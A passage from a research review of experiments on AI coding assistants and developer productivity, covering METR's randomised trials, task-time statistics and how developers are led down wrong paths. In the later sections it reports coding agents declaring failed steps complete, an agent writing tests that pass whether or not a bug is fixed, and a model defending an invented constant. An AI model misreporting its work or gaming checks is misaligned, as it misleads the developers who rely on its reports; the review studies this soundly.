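In four of the five comparisons, more people failed to finish without AI than with it. The differences are mostly small, and some of Peng and colleagues' freelancers may have dropped out for reasons unrelated to the task. Even so, on short, well-defined tasks, assistants seem to have kept people from getting stuck at least as often as they caused people to get stuck. The remaining comparison tested the oldest kind of tool and is the only one in which the researchers traced failures to bad generated code.

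### A longer task, and the next developer

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) used a larger task and also tested whether using AI created extra work for other developers later. In the first stage, participants submitted 76 solutions that added a feature to a Java web application, 39 written with AI and 37 without. Other developers, randomly assigned code written with or without AI, then extended some of these solutions without using AI. Almost all the participants were professionals, and the experiment ran in late 2024 and early 2025, before coding agents were common.

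In the first stage, the median time was 30.7% shorter with AI. For people who habitually used AI tools, the estimated reduction was about 56%. The longest time in the data came from someone without AI who did not know Java well and had to read up on the basics. However, the researchers did not assign AI at random but gave it to people who already preferred working with it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

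Participants described both kinds of long delay in their comments. One said that Copilot had pointed to the wrong problem during early debugging and wasted time. Another, who had not programmed in Java for 15 years, said the task would have taken much longer without AI. Across both stages, only one of the 25 comments about trouble setting up the software came from someone using AI, although AI users made up about a quarter of the participants. Setup problems often take hours, so this is modest evidence that AI shortens some of the longest tasks.

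In the second stage, the median time was 136 minutes for people extending AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for people extending other code. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. A separate statistical model gives an average saving of 12.6% when a habitual AI user had written the original code, with an interval from 46% faster to 33% slower. Borg and colleagues found no sign that AI-assisted code slows down the next developer, but they could not rule out a slowdown large enough to cancel a good part of the first developer's saving. They had hoped for 128 participants in this stage and got 75.

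About half the participants did not work in one sitting, so the researchers replaced many recorded times with people's own estimates. They also removed 11 times of more than 16 hours as unreasonable. Eight of these were from the first stage, three with AI and five without, and made up about a tenth of that stage's data. Most of the long times were probably due to breaks and sleep, but the cutoff would also have removed any case where someone really struggled with a task for two days.

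Such decisions can change an average even when they affect only one person. The longest time kept in the second-stage data was 13 hours, for a developer who extended AI-assisted code. That figure excludes another 12 to 16 hours that the developer spent relearning Java and trying out solutions. Including those hours would raise the average for AI-assisted code by about 18 to 25 minutes but would not change the median. The extra hours also had little to do with AI, since the developer's unfamiliarity with modern Java would have been a problem with any code.

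About two thirds of the people assigned to each group never submitted a working solution. Most of them never started, but in the first stage 20 people assigned to AI and 23 assigned to work without it never submitted a valid solution, and another 9 and 8, respectively, dropped out. These numbers are too similar to suggest a large bias in either direction, but the results describe only people who volunteered, started and persisted.

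### An experiment in which the spread narrowed

The strongest evidence from set tasks against a heavier tail comes from *Design-System-Aware Development with AI*, the July 2026 study of interface building at a Brazilian technology company. Of its 49 developers, 7 worked manually, 21 used the company's design system (a library of standard interface components and rules), and 21 used it with an AI assistant that had access to it. The table gives average times in minutes, with standard deviations in brackets.

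| Platform | Manual | Design system | Design system and AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Angular | 536 (145) | 217 (85) | 164 (42) |
| iOS | 593 (160) | 374 (112) | 316 (51) |
| Android | 388 (110) | 213 (75) | 163 (35) |

AI and the design system together cut average times by 47% to 69% compared with manual work. Most of that reduction came from the design system. Adding AI cut the average by 16% to 24% compared with using the design system alone.

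AI had a larger effect on the spread of times, roughly halving the standard deviation on every platform compared with the design system alone. The standard deviation also fell relative to the mean, from 39% to 26% on Angular and from 30% to 16% on iOS, so shorter times alone don't explain the drop. With about seven people per cell, a halving on one platform could easily be chance, but chance is less likely to produce it on all three. The AI group also delivered more of the required design, 96% compared with 85%, so they did not save time by leaving things out.

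The manual figures are much less reliable. They come from seven people across three platforms, and two of the averages exceed the experiment's intended eight-hour limit. The recorded times include breaks, which lasted up to 195 minutes for manual workers and 90 for the AI group. The manual group delivered only 68% of the required design, so its times may understate how long the full job would have taken.

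The experiment also kept developers from working long on a mistaken approach. Specialists checked each section of the interface as soon as a developer submitted it and sent back anything incorrect, so someone who misunderstood a layout would find out before building the rest of the screen on it. In ordinary work, reviewers may not see the code until the whole feature is done. The narrower spread is therefore good evidence about AI use with frequent expert checks and a detailed picture of the goal, but a group of 21 is too small to rule out rare failures.

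### Wrong answers that look like quick ones

An assistant can also do harm without taking any extra time. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced higher-quality results. The researchers also chose a business case that the model tended to get wrong, whose right answer required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes.

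On that case, people with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. The web summary *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) reports that 84.5% of people without AI were correct, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had it. Overall, the rate of wrong answers more than doubled with AI. MIT Sloan's summary of the research adds that even highly skilled workers could not easily tell which tasks were beyond the model.

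The recorded times leave out the time needed to correct these answers later. Suppose AI saved 30 minutes on every case like this one. With 19 extra wrong answers in every hundred, the saving would disappear if each took an average of about 158 minutes to correct. The experiment did not track the answers further, so the actual correction time is unknown. Programming experiments that require every test to pass avoid part of this problem, because their recorded times include some of the repair work.

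### How the choice of task limits losses

Researchers usually pilot their tasks to make sure people can finish them. Paradis and colleagues tested their task on eight engineers and expected it to take between half an hour and two and a half hours. Shen and Tamkin cut five tasks to two after their pilots. Peng and colleagues gave every participant the tests that the finished program had to pass. These choices are sensible for measuring a typical saving, but they remove the vague goals, missing information and late feedback that can keep someone on a wrong approach for days.

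The time limit caps the remaining losses. Suppose a task takes 25 minutes by hand and AI usually saves 5. With a 35-minute limit, a failure can add at most 10 minutes to the recorded time, so a third of all attempts would have to lose the full 10 minutes to bring the average saving to zero. If each failure added four hours instead, 2% would be enough. The limit also caps the measured savings, because it hides how long people would have struggled without AI.

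*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts Peng and colleagues' self-contained task with METR's trial on developers' own projects, and suggests that coding tools can exceed expectations when the work is constrained and well defined. That seems plausible, although the two experiments also used different tools and participants with different levels of experience.

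Set-task experiments have so far rarely tested agents. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* reviews the main productivity experiments and classifies the tools in all of them as code completion or chat. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that studies of coding agents are few and their results mixed.

In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), an experiment with a recent agent, ten experienced developers built parts of a web application using GitHub Copilot and the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. All of them had AI, so there is no comparison with unaided work. They could not start the next task until the current one passed its tests, and performance was measured by the number of tests passed before time ran out. A developer who took a wrong approach on the second task would end with a low score, but if they were still pursuing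 it when the session stopped, the full time lost would not be recorded.

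## Randomised trials on developers' own work

A trial can also randomise work that people were going to do anyway. Tasks aren't cut off after half an hour, so a developer who takes a wrong approach keeps going until the project accepts the code or the developer gives up. METR ran one trial of this kind in early 2025 and started another that August. In the first, developers were slower with AI. The second weakly suggests a speedup, but developers withheld some of the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

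### The early-2025 trial

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Developers forecast how long each issue, such as a bug report or feature request, would take with and without AI. A coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. The developers earned $150 an hour and chose the order of their work. They reported their active working time, leaving out days spent waiting for a reviewer.

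On issues where AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time. They completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without it, which took two hours each on average. Allowing AI slowed the work by an estimated 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

This slowdown is the effect of being allowed to use AI. In a sample of screen recordings, developers did not prompt a model on about 16% of the issues where AI was allowed, and they used AI on 3 of the 54 issues where it was forbidden. If permission makes a difference only when a developer prompts a model, the slowdown on issues where developers did so was roughly 25%.

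### From log times to hours

Becker and colleagues set out to estimate a ratio of means. To reduce noise, they used a regression on the logarithm of time:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

Here T is the time an issue took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The error ε covers everything else that made the issue quicker or slower. The forecasts predicted actual times fairly well, so including them makes the estimate more precise. The estimate of β was about 0.17, and exp(0.17) is about 1.19, which gives the 19%.

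By itself, exp(β) is a ratio of geometric means. It equals the ratio of ordinary means only if the average of exp(ε) is the same with and without AI. Becker and colleagues assume this when they take the error to be independent of both the AI condition and the forecast. The assumption fails if AI makes times more variable.

Lijo checked the assumption using METR's public data. After allowing for the forecasts, log times had a spread of 0.66 with AI and 0.60 without it. If the errors are lognormal, that difference alone raises the slowdown from 19% to about 23% when it is measured by ordinary means. A Poisson regression, which estimates the ratio of means directly, gave a slowdown of 24%. Lijo's estimates, with 95% intervals, are as follows.

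| Summary | Adjusted for forecasts | Unadjusted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio of geometric means | +18.8% (−0.2% to +41.6%) | +23.0% (+0.8% to +50.0%) |
| Ratio of means | +24.0% (+0.4% to +53.2%) | +33.7% (+8.7% to +64.4%) |

Becker and colleagues reported the unadjusted 34% themselves, and they attribute the gap between it and their 19% to chance, because the issues assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder. Developers had forecast that, without AI, those issues would take an average of 116 minutes and the others 106. Dividing 1.34 by 116/106 gives roughly 1.22, a slowdown of 22%, which is close to the adjusted ratio of means. The harder issues therefore account for most of the gap, and the rest comes from using a different average. For estimating total hours, a slowdown of about 24% is the better starting point.

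The extra spread with AI may be due to chance. If the errors are normal and independent, a difference at least as large as that between 0.66 and 0.60 would arise about three times in ten even if AI had no effect on the spread. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two spreads runs from 0.92, where AI makes times slightly more consistent, to 1.31. The ratio of means is about 3% lower than the ratio of geometric means at the lower end of that interval and about 14% higher at the upper end. The trial therefore cannot show whether AI made the tail of task times heavier.

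### Whether a few disasters made the result

The geometric mean rose in the METR trial. If AI had saved time on most issues and a few disasters had cancelled the saving, the mean would probably have fallen, as it did in the earlier example of a hundred one-hour tasks.

Becker and colleagues also compared the distribution of times. Issues took longer with AI at nearly every percentile, including those in the lower half, where rare, costly failures would not appear. The median forecast was almost the same in both conditions, so harder issues are unlikely to explain the difference in the middle of the distribution. This suggests a general shift towards longer times.

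A few extreme delays could explain the 19% slowdown only if they mostly occurred on very short issues. Suppose AI made no difference to 95% of issues and multiplied the time on the other 5% by some factor. To raise the geometric mean by 19%, that factor would have to be about 31. An issue of average length would then take more than 50 hours, and seven of them, about 5% of the 136 issues done with AI, would exceed the roughly 300 hours that developers spent on all 136. If AI slowed a fifth of the issues instead, it would have to make them take about 2.4 times as long.

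Individual overruns had only a modest effect on the average time per issue. One participant later described using AI on a performance problem that took 4 hours and 7 minutes instead of the expected 30 minutes, and on a batch of tests that took 4 hours and 20 minutes instead of an hour. Even if AI caused the whole combined overrun of about seven hours, it added only about 3 minutes to the average over 136 issues. The unadjusted averages with and without AI differed by about 34 minutes.

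However, AI can speed up most issues and still produce a slowdown at every percentile. Suppose five issues would take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 hours without AI. With AI, the four longest take 1.2, 2.2, 3.2 and 4.2 hours respectively, but the shortest takes 5.2 hours because the developer follows a wrong approach. AI sped up four of the five issues, yet when both sets of times are sorted, each time with AI is 12 minutes longer than its counterpart without AI.

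Nobody did the same issue twice in the METR trial, so the data cannot rule out reshuffling of this kind. Lijo calculated that, given the two distributions of times relative to forecasts, AI could have saved time on as few as 3% of the issues or as many as 82%. The top of that range is implausible because the issues that went worst with AI would have to be the ones that would have gone unusually well without it. But AI could still have saved a little time on many issues and lost a lot on a smaller number. The forecasts were too imprecise to settle this. Even without AI, actual times typically differed by a factor of up to 1.8, in either direction, from the level the forecasts implied.

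The trial was also too small to measure the slow end of the distribution. The slowest tenth of each group was about 14 issues with AI and 11 without it. If one issue in a hundred goes disastrously wrong with AI, a sample of 136 has about a one-in-four chance of containing none of them.

### Issues that the trial left out

The trial mostly excluded the longest jobs. Becker and colleagues asked developers to submit issues that would take at most two hours, or to split larger ones where they could, though their instructions also described issues of under four hours as acceptable. One developer said the work was of the usual kind but came "from the small end". Because there was no limit on how far an issue could overrun its forecast, the trial could still record a developer spending a long time on a mistaken approach. It was less likely to record this in the kind of large, vague project where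 such a mistake can go unnoticed for days.

Developers also deliberately dropped 24 issues after the coin flip, including 11 because the work turned out to be too hard, 5 because it was no longer relevant and 3 because somebody else had done it. Becker and colleagues reviewed these issues, asked the developers about them and concluded that the AI condition was not why they were dropped. Developers left another 13 issues unfinished, 6 with AI and 7 without, despite having committed to complete them. Among developers who left no issues unfinished in this way, the slowdown was 21%.

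The 11 issues that were too hard are a more serious gap for anyone interested in long tasks. They make up about 4% of all the issues that developers finished, dropped or left undone. If each would have taken ten hours to complete, including them would have raised the unadjusted slowdown from 34% to about 68% if all 11 had been in the AI condition, or turned it into a speedup of about 8% if all had been in the other condition. An even split would have left a slowdown of about 23%. The even split is much more likely than either extreme, but the unadjusted result still depends strongly on a few issues that have no completion time.

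Some of the recorded times are also partly estimates. About 12% of the issues had not been through review when the study ended, so Becker and colleagues filled in the average time for changes after review in the same condition, which was 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. They still found slowdowns of 14% and 23% when they tested extreme alternatives, setting the missing time to an hour in one condition and zero in the other. However, filling in an average removes variation. A review that would have uncovered a serious mistake and led to a day of rework is recorded as 15 minutes in the AI condition.

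Developers' self-reported times seem to be less of a problem. On the issues with usable recordings, the estimated slowdown was 25% using the recordings' length and 24% using self-reported times.

### Effects that differ between issues

Critics of the trial have objected that its regression applies the same percentage slowdown from AI to every issue. The regression also treats each issue as unaffected by the others, but developers chose their order of work after the random assignment, and they could get tired or learn to use the tools better along the way.

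Randomisation largely addresses the first objection. Assigning issues at random to be done with or without AI lets the regression estimate the average effect on log time, even if AI speeds up some issues and slows down others. The objection applies more strongly to reading that average as a figure for hours. This reading assumes that the errors are distributed the same way in both conditions, but times with AI tend to spread out more when its effect varies.

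Estimating the size of that variation requires strong assumptions. Suppose the whole increase in spread from 0.60 to 0.66 came from differences in AI's effect between issues, that those differences followed a bell curve on the log scale, and that they were unrelated to anything else about the issue. AI would then have shortened about 27% of the issues. On the worst 5%, it would have added at least 87% to the time, so a two-hour issue would have taken at least 3.7 hours. These would be serious failures, though much milder than turning one hour of work into seven. The estimates depend heavily on the bell curve, which makes extreme effects rare by assumption.

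Becker and colleagues estimated that 75% of the developers were slower with AI, and found larger slowdowns on the kinds of work that developers knew best. AI did not slow developers down on the issues where they had forecast the largest savings, of at least a third of their time. The subgroups are small, but this result suggests that developers had some idea which issues suited the tools, even though they were wrong about the average effect.

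Experience with the tools may also matter, but there is very little evidence for this. The one developer initially known to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer reported more than 100 hours of experience before the study. Including that person's issues brings the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero.

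Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown when they left out up to the first eight AI issues from each developer, so early unfamiliarity with the tools probably did not cause it. Allowing each developer a different baseline speed also made little difference. No developer reported saving one type of issue for times when they had more energy, but the researchers could not rule this out. In *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, a teaching page built on the public data, Reinhart (2025) invites students to consider a model in which the effect of AI, not just baseline speed, varies by developer.

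The width of the interval depends on how the analysis handles repeated observations from the same 16 people. Most of the methods Becker and colleagues tried gave similar intervals, though one that resampled developers and then their issues gave a somewhat wider one. Lijo used a method that leaves out one developer at a time, and its interval just includes zero. The slowdown is therefore likely but not certain, even for these developers and tools. All of these checks concern the average, so a result that passes them may still be uninformative about the longest issues.

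### Uncertainty about the average

The interval from 2% to 39% also doesn't account for variation between trials, which no analysis of a single trial can measure. The true average effect could differ in a similar trial with different developers, projects and training. An informal reanalysis in 2026 allowed for this by using the typical variation between trials in collections of medical and economic experiments.

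In that reanalysis, the probability that AI slows developers down on average, across trials of this kind, was 66% to 79%, depending on the assumptions. The central estimates were slowdowns of 10% to 20%. One version assumed that results vary between trials as much as they do in economic experiments, and its 95% interval for the average effect ran from 55% less time to 193% more. Most of that width comes from this assumption, because a single trial contains almost no information about how much trials differ. Trials in medicine and economics may also be poor guides to trials in software development.

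The reanalysis describes its estimate of AI's effect as heavy-tailed, meaning that very large average speedups or slowdowns in other settings are hard to exclude. This does not imply that individual tasks sometimes take extremely long. If AI made every task exactly 19% longer in one company and exactly 30% shorter in another, the average effect in a third company would be uncertain, but AI would not have caused an extreme delay on any task in the first two. Researchers could also know the average effect precisely while developers still faced a small chance of losing a day on any given task.

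### The late-2025 trial

METR began its second trial after agents such as Claude Code and Codex became more widely used. The trial covered 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and 143 code repositories (METR, 2026). Ten developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a more varied set of projects, some smaller and newer. As before, developers submitted tasks in advance and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI, but it paid them $50 an hour instead of $150.

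| Trial and group | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later estimates point to a speedup, and both intervals include zero. The forum analysis *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* combined the two groups and estimated a 6% speedup. The estimate changed from a 19% slowdown for the original 16 developers to an 18% speedup for the ten who returned. This change can't be attributed to better tools alone, because the group was different, the returning developers had more experience with AI by then, and they may have submitted different kinds of tasks. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any increase in speedup.

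The choice of average also affects the estimate for returning developers, this time in AI's favour. Lijo found a speedup of 18% from the regression on log time and 25% from the Poisson regression. This gap could arise if AI saved proportionally more time on longer tasks or made times more consistent, either of which would make the tail lighter. But the public data contain only nine returning developers by Lijo's count, and Lijo draws no conclusion from the gap.

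METR also had trouble measuring time. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Suppose a task would take an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 15 minutes giving instructions and checking the work, and the agent runs for another hour. Using the agent appears to increase the time taken by 25% if the developer records all 75 minutes, but to reduce it by 75% if the developer records only the 15.

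### Tasks that developers kept back

METR distrusts its results mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR thinks these were often the people who expected the most from the tools. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it.

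This selection effect removes from the trial the tasks on which AI might save whole days. Suppose a developer has 20 tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. Across all 21 tasks, AI cuts the total from 60 hours to 42, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds the long task from the trial, the measured saving is zero.

METR argues that the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. This argument is more convincing for the typical task than for total hours. In the example, the developer withholds fewer than 5% of the tasks. This barely affects the median, but those tasks account for a third of the hours worked by hand.

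Abandoning tasks after random assignment biases the estimate in the same direction. METR reports that some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned mainly the longest ones, the remaining tasks would make unaided work look faster than it was. The lower pay probably made both problems worse, because it gave developers less reason to do tedious work without AI.

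Developers could withhold tasks from METR's trial if they expected AI to save a lot of time on them, but they couldn't do the same for tasks on which AI would unexpectedly waste hours, because they didn't yet know which those were. The trial was therefore more likely to record unexpected losses than expected large savings. This supports METR's view that its estimates are likely to be a lower bound on the true speedup for these developers.

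It is much harder to judge how far the true speedup exceeds the estimates. Developers' expectations are a poor guide, since developers in the first trial had expected AI to save 24% of their time. If the 20-hour task would have taken 15 hours by hand and 10 with AI, it would add a saving of only 9% to the total in the example. But the first trial found that AI did relatively better on issues where developers expected larger savings. The missing tasks were therefore probably better suited to AI than the average task, even if the savings would have been smaller than the developers believed.

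The second trial's data show the same tendency, though weakly. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates a speedup of 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Its author chose the one-hour threshold after some experimentation, partly to obtain a larger difference, and did not estimate the uncertainty. The paper also calculates that the overall speedup would be about 20% if half the relevant work were missing from the sample and resembled the most favourable tasks and developers in it. This figure is not an upper limit, because the missing tasks could be more favourable than any in the sample, such as a job that shrinks from 20 hours to 2.

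Developers' working habits had also changed in ways that timing cannot capture. Some told METR that they now took on different kinds of work to suit what agents do well. Others said that the quality of their finished code, or how much they tested and documented it, depended on whether they had used AI. A trial that fixes the tasks in advance cannot measure the value of work that people would attempt only with an agent.

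METR has considered several new designs, each of which would deal with the longest tasks differently. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay could persuade developers to agree to work without AI, but would leave less time for any single task to go badly wrong. Giving everyone a fixed task would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but would mean returning to the kind of self-contained work used in earlier experiments. Randomly assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would remove the incentive to withhold particular tasks. However, fewer enthusiastic AI users would volunteer for such a trial, and it would need many more participants to detect the same effect.

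## How users are led down wrong paths

Task times show how long a task took, but not what the developer was doing when it took longer than expected. Screen recordings, first-hand accounts and logs of conversations with assistants supply some of that detail. A typical wrong path begins with a plausible but wrong suggestion that the developer checks without noticing the fault. The developer then builds on the suggestion or keeps asking the assistant to repair it, finds the real problem late, discards the work and starts again. The evidence is stronger for the early steps than for the later ones, and most of the evidence on why people persist comes from a few personal accounts.

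### A plausible suggestion

Developers in METR's early-2025 trial accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's generations, according to usage data from 13 of the 16. Becker and colleagues saw some developers try a different prompt after rejecting a generation, while others reverted the changes and gave up.

A developer can reject a bad suggestion in seconds, so a high rejection rate need not mean long delays. Delays depend more on whether failures cluster on the same problems. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, only about 0.3% of problems would need more than ten attempts. Suppose instead that each attempt has an 80% chance of success on most problems, but only a 10% chance on the hardest 12%. The overall acceptance rate is still about 44%, but about 4% of problems need more than ten attempts.

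AI models make many wrong suggestions because they lack relevant knowledge. One developer in the trial said that the maintainers know what data their code will handle, so they keep a particular line for an odd case of backward compatibility, but "the model doesn't know the data". Another participant, who maintains a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to implement a recent web standard. The model kept adding a numeric constant that the standard does not contain. The constant looked right because older parts of the standard do have such constants, and the model kept defending it when challenged. The maintainer knew the standard well enough to reject the constant. Someone newer to the subject might have accepted it, though that is conjecture.

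Guesses like this can waste far more time than an admission of ignorance. If a model replies that it does not know, the developer loses a minute and looks elsewhere, but if it guesses wrongly, her loss depends on how soon she notices. A wrong function name usually produces an error as soon as the code runs, while a wrong assumption about the data may cause no visible trouble for weeks. Tests of factual knowledge can measure how often a model guesses, but not how much time its guesses waste.

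ADTmag (2026) reports that 66% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey named AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite" as a problem, and 45.2% said that debugging AI-generated code takes more time. Because these figures count people rather than tasks, a developer who spends two extra minutes fixing most suggestions and one who lost a whole day to a single bad suggestion could have given the same answer.

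### A check that misses the fault

The developers in METR's trial checked AI output carefully. Three quarters said they read every line of it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Becker and colleagues labelled what developers were doing in screen recordings, at a resolution of about ten seconds. In 44 usable recordings of issues where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output (about 11 minutes of a two-hour issue) and about 4% waiting for it (about 5 minutes).

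These shares do not measure the time that wrong suggestions wasted. Some of the review time went to good code, which also has to be read. The labels describe what a developer was doing at each moment, not whether the work was kept. An hour on a wrong path could include 30 minutes of testing, 15 of prompting and 10 of reading documentation, and only the other 5 would count as review. The shares are also averages, so the same 9% could come from a little checking on every issue or from long repairs on a few.

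The first check on an agent's work is often the agent's own report that it has finished. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents can keep building on their own code over a series of steps. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. In another 26%, it named specific problems but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. The two Claude models reported gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, while the other models did so in at most 37%, so how often users are warned depends on the tool.

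It is also hard to tell from a run's length whether it failed. For the same model and step, failed runs typically lasted about as long as successful ones, with a median ratio of 1.05, so a developer who returns to a finished run has to inspect the work itself. No developers took part in this test, so it did not measure how often or how quickly people would have caught the faults.

A passing test can also mislead users. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) found that one agent, OpenHands, sometimes wrote a test to reproduce a bug without checking that the test revealed it. Such a test might pass whether or not the bug is still there. This is good evidence that faulty checks occur, but it is an inference that they lead to hours of lost work.

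People may also check less when they hand over more of the work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users kept 65% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote virtually all the code, and 56% in sessions where they also contributed. The difference could come from less scrutiny or from better output, and Baumann and colleagues do not claim to know which.

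### Further prompting

When a suggestion fails, the quickest response is to paste in the error message and ask for a fix. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,579 sessions with assistants built into code editors. They found that developers tended to report symptoms and error output instead of diagnosing the bug themselves, and that debugging tended to continue from one message to the next. They identified six recurring kinds of session, one of which was "failure-driven debugging".

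About 58% of these sessions had three messages or fewer, but the average was about 6.5, so a minority of long sessions accounted for much of the conversation. Long sessions weren't necessarily failures, since some were extended joint work on a feature. Most of the code also came from personal or early-stage projects, where people may be happy to experiment.

Agents also get stuck in loops on their own. *Wink* (2026), a study of misbehaving agents in a code editor, describes agents repeating the same or a similar action three or more times in a row, or repeatedly failing to fix errors they introduced. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) traces one loop to its cause. An agent called AIDE fixed one bug and introduced a second, then brought back the first while fixing the second. When asked to debug, it received only the latest faulty version, with no record of earlier attempts. The experts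 who found the loop proposed giving the agent a list of known bugs to avoid. These loops are well documented in agents working alone, but a person who is watching can break one at any time.

Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. Many of these corrections were probably minor, since the most common type of user was an expert with a clear goal who was particular about details. Only about one turn in a thousand lasted close to an hour or more. A wrong path that wastes most of a day is therefore more likely to involve many turns, or work that continues after the session, than a single long turn.

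The 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings don't show long struggles either. In most of them, the user ended the session before the agent delivered anything useful, or the agent did work unrelated to the request. However, the logs end when the session does, so a session would look short even if the developer then spent four hours undoing the damage by hand.

Why people keep prompting is harder to establish. Quentin Anthony, a doctoral student who took part in METR's trial, offers an explanation in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* He compares the model to a button that might solve the whole problem at once, so pressing it again is more attractive than hard debugging. He sets himself time limits but struggles to stop when the answer seems "just so close". Anthony was one of the trial's fastest AI users, with an estimated speedup of 38%, so people who use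 the tools well can feel this temptation too.

Trying another prompt can also be reasonable. Suppose a bug would take an hour to fix by hand and each prompt takes three minutes. One more prompt is worth trying if it has more than a 5% chance of working, because it risks 3 minutes to save 60. At a 1% chance, a developer who never gave up would need 100 prompts on average, or five hours. But she doesn't know the chance, and a nearly correct answer probably leads her to overestimate it.

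Repeated requests sometimes work. Another developer in the trial did not know how to write a certain kind of test for a web interface, and Cursor produced a solution on the third request. After the second request, the exchange would have looked like the start of a wrong path.

A large overrun can also come from many small corrections rather than a single wrong path. The maintainer of the browser project spent more than four hours on a batch of tests instead of one hour. In the account of this kind of work, the agent ignored the project's conventions, then wrote three or four good tests in a row once the prompt was detailed enough, and later went wrong again. Each mistake was quick to fix, but the corrections added up. Someone who saw only the recorded time could not tell this from three hours spent on one bad idea.

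Waiting for the model can also lengthen a wrong path. Anthony believes that people sometimes scroll through social media for half an hour during a 30-second generation. Another participant described the same habit but reported being more disciplined during the trial. He or she expected to recover much of the lost time with a setting that rings a bell when the model finishes. Developers in the trial spent a somewhat larger share of their time idle when they could use AI. Idle time adds to the time every prompt takes, including the successful ones.

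### Late discovery and starting again

A wrong path should waste more time when the fault is discovered late, because more work may depend on it by then. The direct evidence for this is mostly single cases. In *Multi-step SWE*, an agent noticed that its program returned "not a number" where the documentation specified zero. It left the discrepancy because code carried over from the last version behaved the same way, so an earlier fault became the standard for judging later work. The agent ended its run with over three hours unused. In METR's trial, a developer attempting a large restructuring found that the AI had also made odd changes elsewhere in the code, which took time to find and remove.

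When an error in AI output is discovered late, someone other than the original user may have to spend time fixing it. InfoQ reports that engineering leaders in Atlassian's 2026 survey spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. This could be because faults got past the developers or because leaders review more people's work, and the survey result doesn't distinguish between the two.

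The time lost by finding a fault late depends on how much other work relies on the faulty part. If a developer discovers after three hours that one calculation is wrong, she may need ten minutes to correct it. If she finds that the whole design rests on a false assumption, she may lose all three hours, plus the time it took to trace the problem. No source here compares the time lost to faults that developers found early with the time lost to those they found late.

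In Cursor, returning to an earlier checkpoint undoes the assistant's edits in a few seconds, and Becker and colleagues checked that developers could do this. The maintainer of the browser project sometimes restarted a session that had gone wrong and pasted in the same detailed prompt, which usually worked. Reverting takes longer when the developer has mixed her own changes with the assistant's or has saved no clean version. Users also routinely throw away code. Before saving their changes to the project, users in Baumann and colleagues' data deleted about 30% of the code that agents produced. Most of those deletions were presumably small.

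One developer in METR's trial wasted at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then reverted every change and did the work by hand. Another credited AI with saving three hours on an unfamiliar Git feature. The first developer actually spent the lost hour, but the three hours saved are an estimate, because nobody did that work without AI. A large saving is still plausible, since people often get stuck on unfamiliar work without help. Developers in the trial generally found AI more useful on unfamiliar issues, and one said it had located a helper function they hadn't known existed.

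### Why developers believed they had saved time

The developers in METR's trial thought that AI had made them faster, and so did the outside experts whom METR asked for predictions.

| Source of estimate | Change in task time with AI |
| --- | --- |
| Economists, forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| Developers, forecast | −24% |
| Developers, afterwards | −20% |
| Measured in the trial | +19% |

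Developers' tendency to remember the many small savings and forget the few failures that took a lot of time is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap between believed and measured times, because the gap is so large. For work that would take 100 minutes without AI, developers believed they had needed 80 minutes with it, and the trial's estimate is 119. If forgetting explained the whole difference, they would have forgotten a third of their time on AI-allowed issues, or about 100 hours. If all of those hours had been spent on the worst tenth of those issues, each issue would have contained about seven forgotten hours. The two large overruns in the browser maintainer's account were only about three and a half hours each.

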